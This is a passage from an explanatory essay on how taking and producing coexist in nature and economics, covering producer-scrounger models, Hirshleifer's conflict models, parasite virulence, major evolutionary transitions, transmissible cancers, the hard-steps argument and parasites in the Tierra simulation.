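Suppose a flock has ten birds, and each producer finds a patch of ten seeds a day. It eats three before the others arrive and shares the remaining seven equally with all the scroungers, who find nothing themselves but turn up at every patch. A single scrounger among nine producers gets 31.5 seeds a day, while each producer gets 6.5. With nine scroungers and one producer, each scrounger gets 0.7 and the producer gets 3.7. Producers and scroungers do equally well when there are four producers and six scroungers, and every bird then gets four seeds. If all ten birds searched, they would get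 ten each.

In this model, which William Vickery and colleagues worked out in 1991, producers and scroungers get the same amount of food when the share of producers equals the fraction of a patch that the finder eats alone plus one divided by the size of the flock. Here that is 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. If finders ate eight seeds before others arrived, the balance would be nine producers and one scrounger, with nine seeds for each bird. Scroungers therefore do well on food that comes in large piles and takes time to eat, but gain little from food that the finder can swallow at once.

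Kieron Mottley and Luc-Alain Giraldeau tested the idea in 2000 with small captive flocks of spice finches. When the experimenters changed how much a scrounger could get, the birds changed how often they scrounged and settled close to the predicted balance within days. The experiment shows that animals that respond to their own success can reach the same kind of balance as a population under selection. It doesn't demonstrate selection on genes, because the birds got there by adjusting their behaviour.

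### Arms or output

In this model, scroungers put no resources into stealing, and producers put none into stopping them. In reality, both takers and their victims often need weapons. Jack Hirshleifer complains in *The Dark Side of the Force* that economists studied production and exchange in great detail but almost ignored the other way to make a living, which is to take what others have produced or defend one's own goods from them.

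He developed a model that puts both in the same budget. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, give a version in which two equal parties each have resources *R*. Party 1 puts *G*₁ into arms and the rest into production, party 2 does the same with *G*₂, and their joint output is 2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂. No law says who owns it. Party 1 wins all of it with probability

*p*₁ = *G*₁ᵐ/(*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ),

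and party 2 wins it otherwise. The exponent *m* measures how decisive force is. If one side has twice the other's arms, it wins 54 per cent of the time when *m* is 1/4, 67 per cent when *m* is 1 and 89 per cent when *m* is 3.

Party 1 wants to maximise its expected winnings, *p*₁(2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂). One more unit of arms raises its chance of winning by *mp*₁*p*₂/*G*₁ but reduces the output by one unit, which party 1 would have won with probability *p*₁. It stops arming when the gain equals the loss:

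(*mp*₁*p*₂/*G*₁)(2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂) = *p*₁.

Party 2 faces the same problem, so both choose the same *G* and each has an even chance of winning. Putting in *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 1/2 gives *m*(*R* − *G*) = *G*, and therefore

*G*/*R* = *m*/(1 + *m*).

The parties spend half their resources on arms when *m* is 1 and a fifth when *m* is 1/4. Each expects to end up with *R*/(1 + *m*), but would have had *R* if neither had armed. Their arms cancel out, and the waste is the same whether they fight or divide the output according to their strength. The calculation leaves out everything a war would destroy.

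More rivals make things worse. With *n* equal parties, the same reasoning gives a share of *m*(*n* − 1)/(1 + *m*(*n* − 1)).

| Decisiveness *m* | Share spent on arms, two parties | Share spent on arms, ten parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 69% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |

This gives competitors a reason to join together other than producing more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that conflict tends to be less severe when individuals form stable groups, even though the members may then quarrel over what the group has won. They also find that several groups can be more efficient than one if keeping the peace inside a group takes resources.

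### The better producer can lose

Taking can also let the poorer party catch up. Suppose two equally productive parties start with 120 and 80 units, and *m* is 1. Each puts 50 units into arms and expects to win 50 of the 100 units they produce together. The poorer party catches up because it had less to lose by neglecting production. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. But Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith state in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side pulls further ahead when conflict is decisive enough.

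When the parties differ in productivity, the less productive one can end up with more. In one example, each party has 100 units, and party 1 produces four times as much from each unit as party 2. When *m* is 1, party 1 puts about 42 units into arms and party 2 puts in about 83. Party 2 then wins two times in three and can expect 167 units of output, while party 1 can expect 83. If each party could keep what it made, party 1 would have 400 and party 2 would have 100.

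If output turned into offspring, selection in this example would favour the variant that is worse at producing. This is a serious problem for the view that competition rewards productive cooperation. But the example assumes that all output can be fought over and that party 1 can't leave, hide its produce or find a better neighbour. It also assumes that being good at production doesn't make a party good at making weapons. The productive party does better where these assumptions are false, and much of what people call security consists of making them false.

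### What makes force decisive

Decisiveness depends partly on how much luck affects a battle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a proof by Hao Jia that *m* is higher when the outcome is less random. If weather, accidents and confusion often decide who wins, an extra weapon does little to improve a side's chances, so neither side buys many.

Whether taking pays also depends on geography and information. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argues that the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' forces when the battlefield has no special features, both sides are fully informed and their weapons stay fully effective. Where there are refuges, where information is poor or where the winner gets tired and distracted, he thinks the difference between the forces is a better guide. Which measure applies determines whether peace is possible. If the outcome depends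 on the ratio, two disarmed parties can't stay disarmed, because the first to arm even slightly wins everything. If it depends on the difference, arming slightly improves the odds only a little, and an unarmed party still has some chance of keeping its goods.

In Hirshleifer's formula for this second case, party 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(*k*(*G*₂ − *G*₁))), where *k* has the same role as *m*. If two parties both value a fixed prize at *V*, disarmament is stable when *kV* is no more than 4. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, *k* is 0.04 and one side values the prize at 400, the other at 100. The side that values it more spends about 66 on arms and gets 93 per cent of the prize. The other side doesn't resist at all but still keeps 7 per cent, because even an unopposed conqueror has trouble finding and carrying off everything. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based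 on the Hirshleifer Contest*, worked out all the outcomes of this model and sorted them into peace, submission, insurgency and war.

An advantage for defenders is often, but not always, good for everyone. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) models states with no authority above them and finds that their welfare first falls and then rises as attack grows stronger relative to defence. Where attack is already dominant, a small improvement in defence can therefore leave states worse off.

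Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, concludes that such an arrangement can last, with independent parties producing, arming and defending what they have, only if decisiveness is low enough and each party earns enough to survive. Otherwise the system may give way to a hierarchy, or to a scramble in which nobody holds anything for long. A version published as a book chapter gives fish in the open sea as an example of the scramble, because their food moves around so much that defending a territory would be pointless.

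Actual spending on arms is far below the shares in the table. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, put world military spending in 2023 at about 2.3 per cent of world output, with few countries below 1 per cent and Saudi Arabia around 7. Conflict also has costs beyond military budgets. One estimate they report puts its average welfare cost over thirty years at 8 per cent of consumption, and at about half for many poor countries. The figures are usually much lower than in the model, probably mainly because working states protect most property from armed seizure. The model describes life without that protection, which is how some people live.

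### How common taking is

Parasites live on or in another organism and feed on it. Weinstein and Kuris (2016), in *Independent origins of parasitism in Animalia*, found that parasitism had evolved at least 223 separate times in animals, across 15 phyla. Earlier estimates had been around 60, according to National Geographic (2016). Parasitism has also evolved repeatedly outside the animal kingdom. Poulin and Randhawa (2013), in *Evolution of parasitism along convergent lines*, mention more than a hundred separate origins among red algae alone.

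About 40 per cent of animal species may be parasites, though this rough figure depends on how many species remain undescribed. Weinstein and Kuris found that parasitic groups usually produce new species no faster than their free-living relatives, so the figure shouldn't be taken as evidence that becoming a parasite generally makes a lineage flourish. Ten very large groups contain 90 per cent of the described parasitic species, and most of the other lineages in which parasitism evolved produced relatively few.

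The 40 per cent figure understates how common taking is, because it leaves out predators and grazing animals. With those included, most animal species live by taking. The claim that takers lose is therefore false if it means that they die out or stay rare. It is more defensible if it means that their spread is limited, because parasites need hosts and predators need prey, so neither can replace the organisms they live on.

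These counts of species and origins don't measure how much organisms take from others. A single species of tree may support dozens of species of parasitic insects that together weigh much less than the tree. The 223 origins also don't show that parasitism evolves easily, because nobody knows how many lineages had the opportunity to become parasitic but didn't.

### Do partnerships break down?

A mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both, such as the one between bees and flowers, or between many plants and the fungi on their roots. Each side would seem to gain by giving a little less, so biologists long suspected that mutualisms would tend to turn into parasitism.

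Yucca moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay eggs in them, and their larvae eat some of the seeds. In the 1990s Olle Pellmyr and colleagues described species of yucca moth that had stopped pollinating. These moths lay their eggs in fruit from flowers that other moths pollinated, and their larvae still eat the seeds.

In a 2011 survey of bacteria that live with animals, plants and other hosts, Joel Sachs and colleagues found that mutualisms between bacteria and hosts had arisen and broken down many times. In 2014 they reconstructed the family tree of the Proteobacteria, a very large group of bacteria, and inferred between 34 and 39 origins of mutualism. More of these mutualists descended from parasites than from free-living bacteria, and few had gone back to either way of life. Megan Frederickson concluded in her 2017 review, *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown*, that mutualisms are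 not about to collapse.

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that partnerships are always about to collapse, but it is weaker evidence that they last, because a partnership that ended in extinction leaves no living species to count. Sachs and colleagues inferred from the shape of the evolutionary tree that mutualist lineages of Proteobacteria die out faster than they split, though inferences about extinction from living species are notoriously uncertain.

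Mutualisms seldom decay, partly because partners can punish cheating. Soybeans house bacteria in lumps on their roots, where the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form that the plant can use. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some of these lumps with a gas mixture that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria inside could provide very little to the plant. The plants cut the supply of oxygen to those lumps, and the bacteria inside reproduced only about half as much as those in other lumps. Selection can favour this response without any foresight by the plant, because a soybean that feeds useless bacteria has less left over for seeds.

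### How much harm a parasite should do

Selection favours whichever strain of a parasite infects the most new hosts, so parasites don't necessarily evolve to be harmless. Killing the host destroys the parasite's home, but a strain that spares its host may spread more slowly because it multiplies less.

The standard model, which Roy Anderson and Robert May developed around 1980, makes the trade-off explicit. Let *α* be the rate at which the infection kills its hosts, and let *μ* be the combined rate at which hosts recover or die of something else. An infection then lasts 1/(*μ* + *α*) on average. If the host infects others at a rate *β*, the number of new infections from each case is

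*R*₀ = *β*/(*μ* + *α*).

If *β* didn't depend on *α*, the mildest strain would win. But suppose a parasite has to do more damage to produce more offspring, and *β* grows as *α*ˢ, with *s* between 0 and 1. Then *R*₀ is highest when *α* = *μs*/(1 − *s*), and the share of infected hosts that the disease kills, *α*/(*μ* + *α*), is exactly *s*. With *s* = 1/2, quadrupling the death rate doubles transmission, and the most successful strain kills half of its hosts. If *s* reaches 1, deadlier strains always do better.

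The best-known example is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control its rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits. Within a few years, strains that killed between 70 and 95 per cent had become the most common. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, so a rabbit that lived a few weeks longer infected more mosquitoes. The mildest strains also spread less, because rabbits recovered from them too soon and had less virus in their skin. The rabbits later evolved resistance, and the virus evolved ways around some of it.

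High virulence persists wherever a host's death does the parasite little harm. Paul Ewald argued in 1983 that diseases carried by mosquitoes can be severe because mosquitoes will still bite someone too ill to move. Anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades after an infected animal dies. A parasitoid wasp's larva eats a caterpillar from the inside, and the caterpillar's death is a normal part of the wasp's life cycle. Poulin and Randhawa count parasitoids and parasites that castrate their hosts among six strategies on which unrelated lineages of parasites have converged. Both strategies are stable, rather than stages on the way to mutualism.

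Competition inside the host can also keep virulence high. If several strains infect the same animal, a strain that exploits the host less leaves more for the others, as a cooperator does in a group of defectors. Restraint also loses its advantage when something else, such as a vaccine, keeps the host alive. Andrew Read and colleagues showed this in 2015 with Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens. The deadliest strains killed unvaccinated birds before the birds could spread much virus. Vaccinated birds caught the same strains but survived and spread them for weeks.

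A parasite with several host species may wipe out one and survive in another. The chytrid fungus that infects the skin of frogs and salamanders had contributed to the decline of about 500 species by 2019, and 90 of those were probably extinct. Some amphibians carry the fungus without getting very ill, so it doesn't depend on the ones it kills.

### When a taker can spread only through its host

If a parasite can spread only to its host's offspring, its fitness depends on how many offspring the host has. The trade-off in the model then disappears, because harming the host more no longer increases transmission.

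James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested this in 1991 with a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus leaks out of the cell without killing it, but slows the cell's growth. The team compared a harmful form of the virus with a gentler one. When they prevented the viruses from infecting new cells, a virus could multiply only when its host divided, and the gentler form took over. It lost this advantage when the viruses could also spread by infection. In a later experiment, Sharon Messenger, Molineux and Bull let the viruses infect new cells either every day or only every eight days. The viruses that waited eight days evolved to do less harm and also produced fewer copies of themselves, as the trade-off predicts.

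A partner can also turn into a taker when it gains a way to leave its host. Sachs and Thomas Wilcox worked with the algae that live inside a species of jellyfish and supply it with food. They passed some algae from parent jellyfish to offspring and made others move between unrelated jellyfish. The algae that had to move came to multiply and spread faster, and the jellyfish that hosted them grew less.

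The biologist Kwang Jeon watched a harmful infection become something the host needed. In 1966 he noticed that bacteria had infected one of his laboratory strains of *Amoeba proteus*, with tens of thousands in each cell. The infected amoebae grew slowly and many died, but Jeon kept the survivors going, and they recovered over the following years. When he then moved nuclei between cells, a nucleus from the infected strain could no longer support a cell without bacteria, though injecting the bacteria often saved the cell. Later work found that the infected amoebae had stopped making their own version of an essential enzyme and relied on the bacteria's.

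This was a single strain in one laboratory, and Jeon's care helped the infected amoebae survive a period that might have killed them in a pond. Their dependence on the bacteria also doesn't show that they benefited, since an amoeba that has lost an enzyme and gets it from its bacteria may be no better off than its ancestors that made it themselves. But the bacteria now had little to gain from harming the amoebae, because in Jeon's cultures they multiplied only as fast as the amoebae that carried them.

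## How groups of competitors become single organisms

Jeon's amoebae ended up unable to live without their bacteria. Such dependence is one mark of a major transition, a concept John Maynard Smith and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry set out in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their eight transitions as replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and proteins, complex cells, sex, multicellular bodies, colonies and human societies. Complex, or eukaryotic, cells have a nucleus and nearly always mitochondria, the compartments that release energy from food. Bacteria and archaea, the two groups of simpler cells, have neither.

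Critics complained that the list mixed different kinds of change. Human societies, for example, arose without turning free-living people into parts of a larger individual, as Mills and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, dropped sex from the list, combined the origins of chromosomes and the first cells into one entry, and added plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae photosynthesise. He kept human societies because language was a new way to pass on information.

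*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) uses a narrower definition of a major transition, with two conditions. The members of a group must be unable to reproduce outside it, and they must have so little conflict that the group acts like one organism. Animal bodies and honeybee colonies meet both conditions, but human societies meet neither, so evidence about bodies doesn't automatically apply to states.

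### Relatives and strangers

The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into fraternal ones, which join relatives, and egalitarian ones, which join unrelated partners. Bodies and insect colonies arose through fraternal transitions, while the complex cell arose through an egalitarian one that began when an archaeon or something like it took in the bacterial ancestor of mitochondria.

Relatives can let a few members do all the reproducing because they share genes. A skin cell leaves no descendants after its body dies, but the body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Unrelated partners must all keep reproducing, because one can't produce the other. In a lichen, which is a partnership between a fungus and an alga, no fungal cell can produce an alga. Szathmáry therefore thinks that kinship does most to control conflict in fraternal transitions, which unite relatives, and that fair shares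 of reproduction do most in egalitarian transitions, which unite unrelated partners.

### Forming a group

Cells can form a group by staying together after they divide or by gathering from different places. Either way, the group must offer some advantage, such as being too big for a predator to swallow.

This step can be quick in the laboratory. In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported an experiment in which they let ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast settle once a day and moved only the yeast that had sunk to the bottom into fresh liquid. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, these clusters can appear in as little as seven days because they need only one mutation, which disables the gene *ACE2* so that daughter cells stay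 attached to their mothers.

*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same procedure with a dairy yeast that diverged from baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. All ten populations evolved clusters by the tenth daily round, after about 70 generations.

Bodies evolve less easily than these results suggest. The experimenters rewarded sinking every day, and *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that this isn't meant to copy any particular pressure in nature. Baker's yeast also descends from fungi with multicellular bodies, so it may have kept some useful traits. When Ratcliff's team tried a similar method on *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga with no known multicellular ancestors, only one of ten populations formed clusters. Two of five did in a later experiment, led by Matthew Herron, that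 exposed the algae to a predator that ate them.

Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues continued the selection on snowflake yeast for 600 daily rounds and published the results in 2023. In populations that did not use oxygen, the clusters became visible to the naked eye, 20,000 times larger than their ancestors and 10,000 times tougher. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* attributes this to looser packing, stronger bonds between cells, and entangled branches that held a cluster together even when one bond broke. Yeast that competed for scarce oxygen grew only about six times larger, probably because oxygen barely reaches the inside of a big cluster. In 2025 the team reported that the large snowflakes had doubled their whole genome early in the experiment and kept the extra copies for about 1,000 days.

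### Keeping the parts from competing

A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, all descended from one fertilised egg. This single-cell bottleneck is the simplest protection against cheats. Suppose a mutation makes cells divide faster but harms the body. In the body where the mutation arises, mutant cells outgrow their neighbours. But if the mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the resulting offspring carries it, so none has neighbours without it to exploit. In terms of Price's equation, the bottleneck puts nearly all the variation between bodies rather than within them.

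Snowflake yeast has a single-cell bottleneck because of how its clusters grow. Each cluster is a branching tree of cells, so when a branch breaks off, all its cells descend from the one at its base. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflakes with floc, a yeast that forms groups when separate cells stick together. Under the same daily selection for growth and sinking, floc improved almost entirely by growing faster, while snowflakes improved mainly in how well their groups survived. Although both yeasts lived in groups, the bottleneck changed which traits selection favoured.

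Sexual reproduction brings two sets of genes together in one body, and either copy of a gene could spread by keeping the other out of the eggs or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both copies an even chance, so a gene can do better only by helping the whole body leave more offspring. Some genes get around this by destroying sperm that lack them. If a rare gene gets into 95 per cent of its carriers' eggs and sperm instead of 50, it spreads as long as carriers have more than 1/(2 × 0.95), or 53 per cent, as many offspring as others do. It can therefore spread even if it nearly halves its carriers' offspring. Most other genes in the body are then passed on less often, so selection favours any of them that suppress the gene responsible.

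Mitochondria have their own genes and multiply inside the cell. If both parents passed them on, two unrelated populations of mitochondria would compete in every child, and the faster-multiplying one could take over even if it released less energy. In most animals and plants, only the mother passes on her mitochondria, which keeps different lineages apart. But this causes another conflict, because mitochondria in males are not passed on. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which leaves more resources for seeds.

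Honeybee workers police one another's reproduction. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so workers can have sons without mating. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. If the queen has mated with *n* males, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons averages 1/8 + 1/(4*n*). When *n* is 1, this is 3/8, so a worker benefits more genetically if her sisters have sons than if the queen does. When *n* is 12, it is only about 0.15, and selection favours workers that eat one another's eggs and spare the queen's. Honeybee queens usually mate with a dozen or more males, and policing is so thorough that only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

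Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, points out that each transition depends on earlier ones. The first clumps of identical cells had no conflict among their members, but only because their ancestors had already brought cheating genes and mitochondria under control.

### Comparing species

If conflict is the main obstacle, groups of close relatives should have gone further than others towards becoming single organisms. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested this prediction with 168 species. In 149, cells stay with their parents after dividing, so each group is a clone. In the other 19, separate cells gather and may be genetically different. Fisher and colleagues asked which species must form a group to complete their life cycle and which can also live as single cells.

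| How the group forms | Lineages | Lineages that must form groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cells stay with their parents | 12 | 9 |
| Separate cells gather | 5 | 0 |

All nine successes were clonal, which would happen less than one time in a hundred if successes fell at random among the 17 lineages. Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They seemed to form larger groups too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

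The slime mould *Dictyostelium* takes the other route. Its amoebae feed alone and gather when they starve. Some then die to form a stalk that holds up the rest as spores. Relatedness in a wild group can be as high as 0.98, yet the slime mould has never evolved a permanent body. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment in which the amoebae lost the ability to build these stalked structures after generations in groups with low relatedness.

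Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, ran the corresponding test in eusocial insects, whose workers raise the queen's young. If the mother mates with only one male, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. Selection then favors helping whenever a worker adds more siblings than she gives up in offspring. With two fathers, the average relatedness among siblings is 3/8 in species where both sexes have two parents, so a helper must add more than four siblings for every three offspring she gives up.

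Hughes and colleagues studied 267 species of ants, bees and wasps from eight lineages in which eusociality had evolved separately. They inferred that the ancestral females in all eight lineages mated with one male. Queens that mate with many males appeared only in lineages whose workers had already lost the ability to mate and take over as queen.

E. O. Wilson thought that close relatedness was a result of eusociality and not a cause. Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* reports his objection that the study left out many lineages that never became eusocial. He was right that they matter, because if females in most solitary species also mated once, finding the same thing in eight eusocial lineages would be weak evidence about what caused eusociality. But the study does count against Wilson's own view, which gave no reason to expect close relatedness when eusociality began.

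Even a family with one father has more conflict than a clone. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict played almost no part in the origin of bodies or colonies, because helpers lost nothing by raising siblings. Bourke agrees about bodies, but points out that a larva in a colony can gain by becoming a queen, because she would be related to her own young by 1/2 and to a sister's by only 1/4 or 3/8. In *Melipona* bees, where larvae can choose whether to become queens, 5 to 14 per cent compete to do so, far more than the colony needs. Bourke's distinction seems right, and it may help explain why colonies needed policing and early bodies didn't.

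West and colleagues find that policing had little to do with the origin of bodies or insect colonies, which is awkward for John Stewart's theory that cooperation needs a manager to restrain defectors. Policing became important later, in some colonies that could no longer break up. So the most successful groups in the history of life mostly avoided having to restrain unrelated competitors. West and colleagues also argue that larger benefits can't make up for low relatedness, because they may make helping worthwhile but members will still disagree about who should reproduce.

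### Cheats that became seeds

In one experiment, cheats helped a group reproduce. Paul Rainey and colleagues grow the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in still glass vials. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity* describes how mutants that produce a sticky polymer form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making the polymer slows a cell's growth, so cheats, which are new mutants that don't make it, spread through the mat until it weakens and sinks.

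A mat that sinks leaves no offspring. Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats might let mats reproduce, because cheats can swim away and their descendants can mutate back into sticky cells that start another mat. The cheats would then act as eggs and sperm, with the mat as the body.

Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose, Kerr and Rainey published a test in 2014 with two treatments, each using 15 sets of eight vials. In one treatment, each mat had six days to grow and produce cheats, which then had three days on their own to produce new sticky cells. A line died out if its mat collapsed or it failed to produce the next type, and a surviving line replaced it. In the other treatment, the team removed the cheats and started each new mat from sticky cells.

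After ten cycles, mats in both treatments had become better at producing new mats. Where cheats were part of the cycle, the mats improved even though their cells grew less well. In one line, a mutation made a short stretch of DNA easy to alter and restore, creating a genetic switch that let the line change type more reliably. In a longer experiment that Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Rainey published in 2025, one lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, so the lineage could keep switching type as conditions required.

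Hammerschmidt and colleagues described the 2014 result as a decoupling of the group's fitness from the fitness of its cells. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, including Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey, argue in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022) that this description is wrong. A mat's descendants are made of cells, so group fitness and cell fitness must agree if researchers measure both over the same long period. Evolution instead changed how cells made the trade-off between growing quickly now and having descendants in later mats.

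The cycle depended on the experimenters, who moved the cells and decided which lines died. Rainey's group imagines a natural equivalent in a pond of reeds. Each reed supports one mat, and when a mat collapses, swimming cells from another can settle there. In 2020 Rose and colleagues let swimming cells from different lines compete in the same vial instead of keeping the lines separate, and selection favoured fast-growing cells over cells that built good mats. Cheats can therefore serve as seeds, but only where something keeps the offspring of different groups apart.

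### Dividing the work

Members of a group gain by specialising if doing more of one task makes them better at it. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between swimming and reproduction. If a cell's output is the square of its effort, two cells that split their effort evenly produce 0.5 of each in total, while two specialists produce 1 of each. If output is instead the square root of effort, specialising makes the group worse off, because the generalists produce 1.41 of each and the specialists still produce 1.

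Some tasks also interfere with each other. Cyanobacteria release oxygen during photosynthesis, but oxygen destroys the enzyme they need to take nitrogen from the air. In some species that grow as chains of cells, certain cells in each chain stop photosynthesizing and supply the others with nitrogen.

Specialists may eventually lose the ability to live alone. The queens of some termites can't rear their own young, and their workers can't reproduce. Partners from different species also lose genes they no longer need. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, and the cell's nucleus now carries the instructions for nearly all of the thousand or so proteins they use. West and colleagues attribute some of these losses to chance, which strongly affects small asexual populations. They add that biologists have barely studied why specialists lose particular abilities.

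Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this contingent irreversibility. The parts could in principle become independent again, but they would have to regain many lost abilities at once. Eric Libby and Ratcliff proposed in 2014 that even simple groups can evolve traits that would put their cells at a disadvantage if they lived alone again. Snowflake yeast with large clusters evolved a higher rate of cell death, and Ratcliff's team thinks that dead cells act as weak points where the cluster can break and reproduce. If a mutation made the yeast single-celled again, the cells would still die at the higher rate but no longer benefit from it.

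Some transitions have reversed. Yeasts descend from multicellular fungi but became single-celled again. Several lineages of algae have lost their plastids, and the gut microbe *Monocercomonoides* has lost its mitochondria. In the last two cases the partnership ended when one partner disappeared, and no mitochondrion is known to have gone back to living alone.

### Cancer

Because of the single-cell bottleneck, a body's cells start out genetically identical, but they accumulate mutations as they divide. If a mutated cell escapes the usual limits on growth, its descendants may form a tumour. Bodies have evolved defences, such as genes that make damaged cells destroy themselves. Elephants have far more cells than people but don't get more cancer, perhaps partly because they have 20 copies of one such gene, *TP53*, while people have one.

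A cancer usually dies with its host. The next body starts from an egg, so the tumour leaves no descendants, any improvement in its ability to spread through the body is lost, and selection among tumours has to start again.

Transmissible cancers escape this limit. Rainey (2026) treats them as animal cells that have become independent lineages, though the paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is mainly about whether people and AI could form new evolutionary units. One such cancer has spread among dogs for thousands of years, mostly during mating, and all its tumours descend from the cells of a single dog. It has replaced its worn-out mitochondria several times with ones from its hosts. Tasmanian devils spread tumours by biting each other's faces, and the disease has reduced their numbers by roughly two-thirds since the 1990s. Other cancers pass between clams, mussels and cockles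 through seawater.

Biologists know of only about a dozen lineages of transmissible cancer. Most cancers have no chance to spread between animals, because they would need a way to reach another animal and then have to survive its immune system. The rarity of these lineages shows how well bodies usually contain cheating cells. But as Bourke points out, lineages of organisms in which internal conflict became overwhelming may have died out.

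### Many bodies, one complex cell

According to Szathmáry, multicellularity evolved separately more than 20 times. Most of these origins led only to small, simple groups. Fisher and colleagues count five lineages with complex bodies: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae. All five consist of complex cells, although bacteria had far longer to evolve such bodies. Simple groups therefore evolve readily, but large bodies seem to need a kind of cell that apparently arose only once.

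Nobody knows quite how complex cells arose, and in 2015 Szathmáry judged their origin more obscure than it had seemed twenty years earlier. Mitochondria provide more energy for each gene, which may be why complex cells could maintain large genomes. But Szathmáry thinks the host could have evolved the ability to swallow other cells before it had mitochondria, while others think it needed mitochondria first.

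One explanation for the single origin is that the event was extremely unlikely. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare* (2021), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall built on Brandon Carter's argument that observers will find unlikely steps in their own past. Suppose an event has the same small chance of happening each year on planets that stay habitable for 5 billion years. If the average wait is 50 billion years, the event usually doesn't happen in time, but on the few planets where it does, it takes 2.46 billion years on average. If the average wait is 5,000 billion years, those planets are about a hundred times rarer, but the event still takes only 2.50 billion years on average on them.

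When several such steps must happen in order, they tend to be evenly spaced on planets where all of them happen, even if some are much harder than others. The major steps towards humans were at least hundreds of millions of years apart, and humans appeared fairly late in the period when Earth can support complex life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that the expected time for such steps to happen probably exceeds Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

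The timing is weak evidence for the largest of those figures. As the example shows, a hard step and one a hundred times harder leave almost the same record. The model's estimate of how improbable the steps were therefore depends heavily on which waiting times the researchers considered plausible before looking at the dates.

Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They propose that complex cells, animals and people took so long to appear because the early Earth was unsuitable for them, and each became possible only when conditions changed. Oxygen is the clearest example, since large animals need much more of it than the air contained for most of Earth's history. A step may also look unique because the first lineage to take it prevented others from doing so, or because other lineages that took it died out.

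Plastids give this last suggestion some support. The plastids of plants and most algae descend from a single captured bacterium, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* captured a different photosynthetic bacterium much later, about 60 million years ago by Szathmáry's figure. Without this second case, biologists could easily have thought the first was unique. No one has found a second case for mitochondria. Neither the dates nor the single origin can show whether that is because such a merger is improbable, because complex cells kept out later rivals, or because the rivals left no trace.

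## Theft and cooperation among self-copying programs

Researchers can rerun evolution inside a computer, which they can't do with the origin of complex cells. They can start many populations from the same conditions and record every copy and every change. They can also set how much a thief takes and how much is lost in the transfer, which is hardly possible in studies of sparrows. But the programmer chooses the rules of the simulated world, so a result may depend on a rule that has no counterpart anywhere else.

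### Parasites in Tierra

All known life probably shares a common ancestor, so biologists have only one example of life to study. Thomas Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware, built a simulated computer called Tierra in the early 1990s to create a second example, as he explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Tierra's memory held about 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a handwritten program of 80 instructions that copied itself into free memory, sometimes with errors. The copies competed for processor time, which stood in for energy, and for memory, which stood in for living space.

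Ray hadn't written any parasites, but they soon evolved. A program in Tierra finds a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and the search can extend into other programs. Some mutants lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. These mutants were shorter, so they took less time to copy, but they couldn't replace their hosts because they needed the hosts' code.

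Programs then evolved that were immune to the parasites, followed by parasites that got around the immunity. Next came hyper-parasites, which used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites to extinction. In the uniform populations that remained, some programs evolved that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, and cheats then invaded those groups. Tierra produced both cooperation and theft without anyone designing either, and neither permanently eliminated the other.

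### Programs from random code

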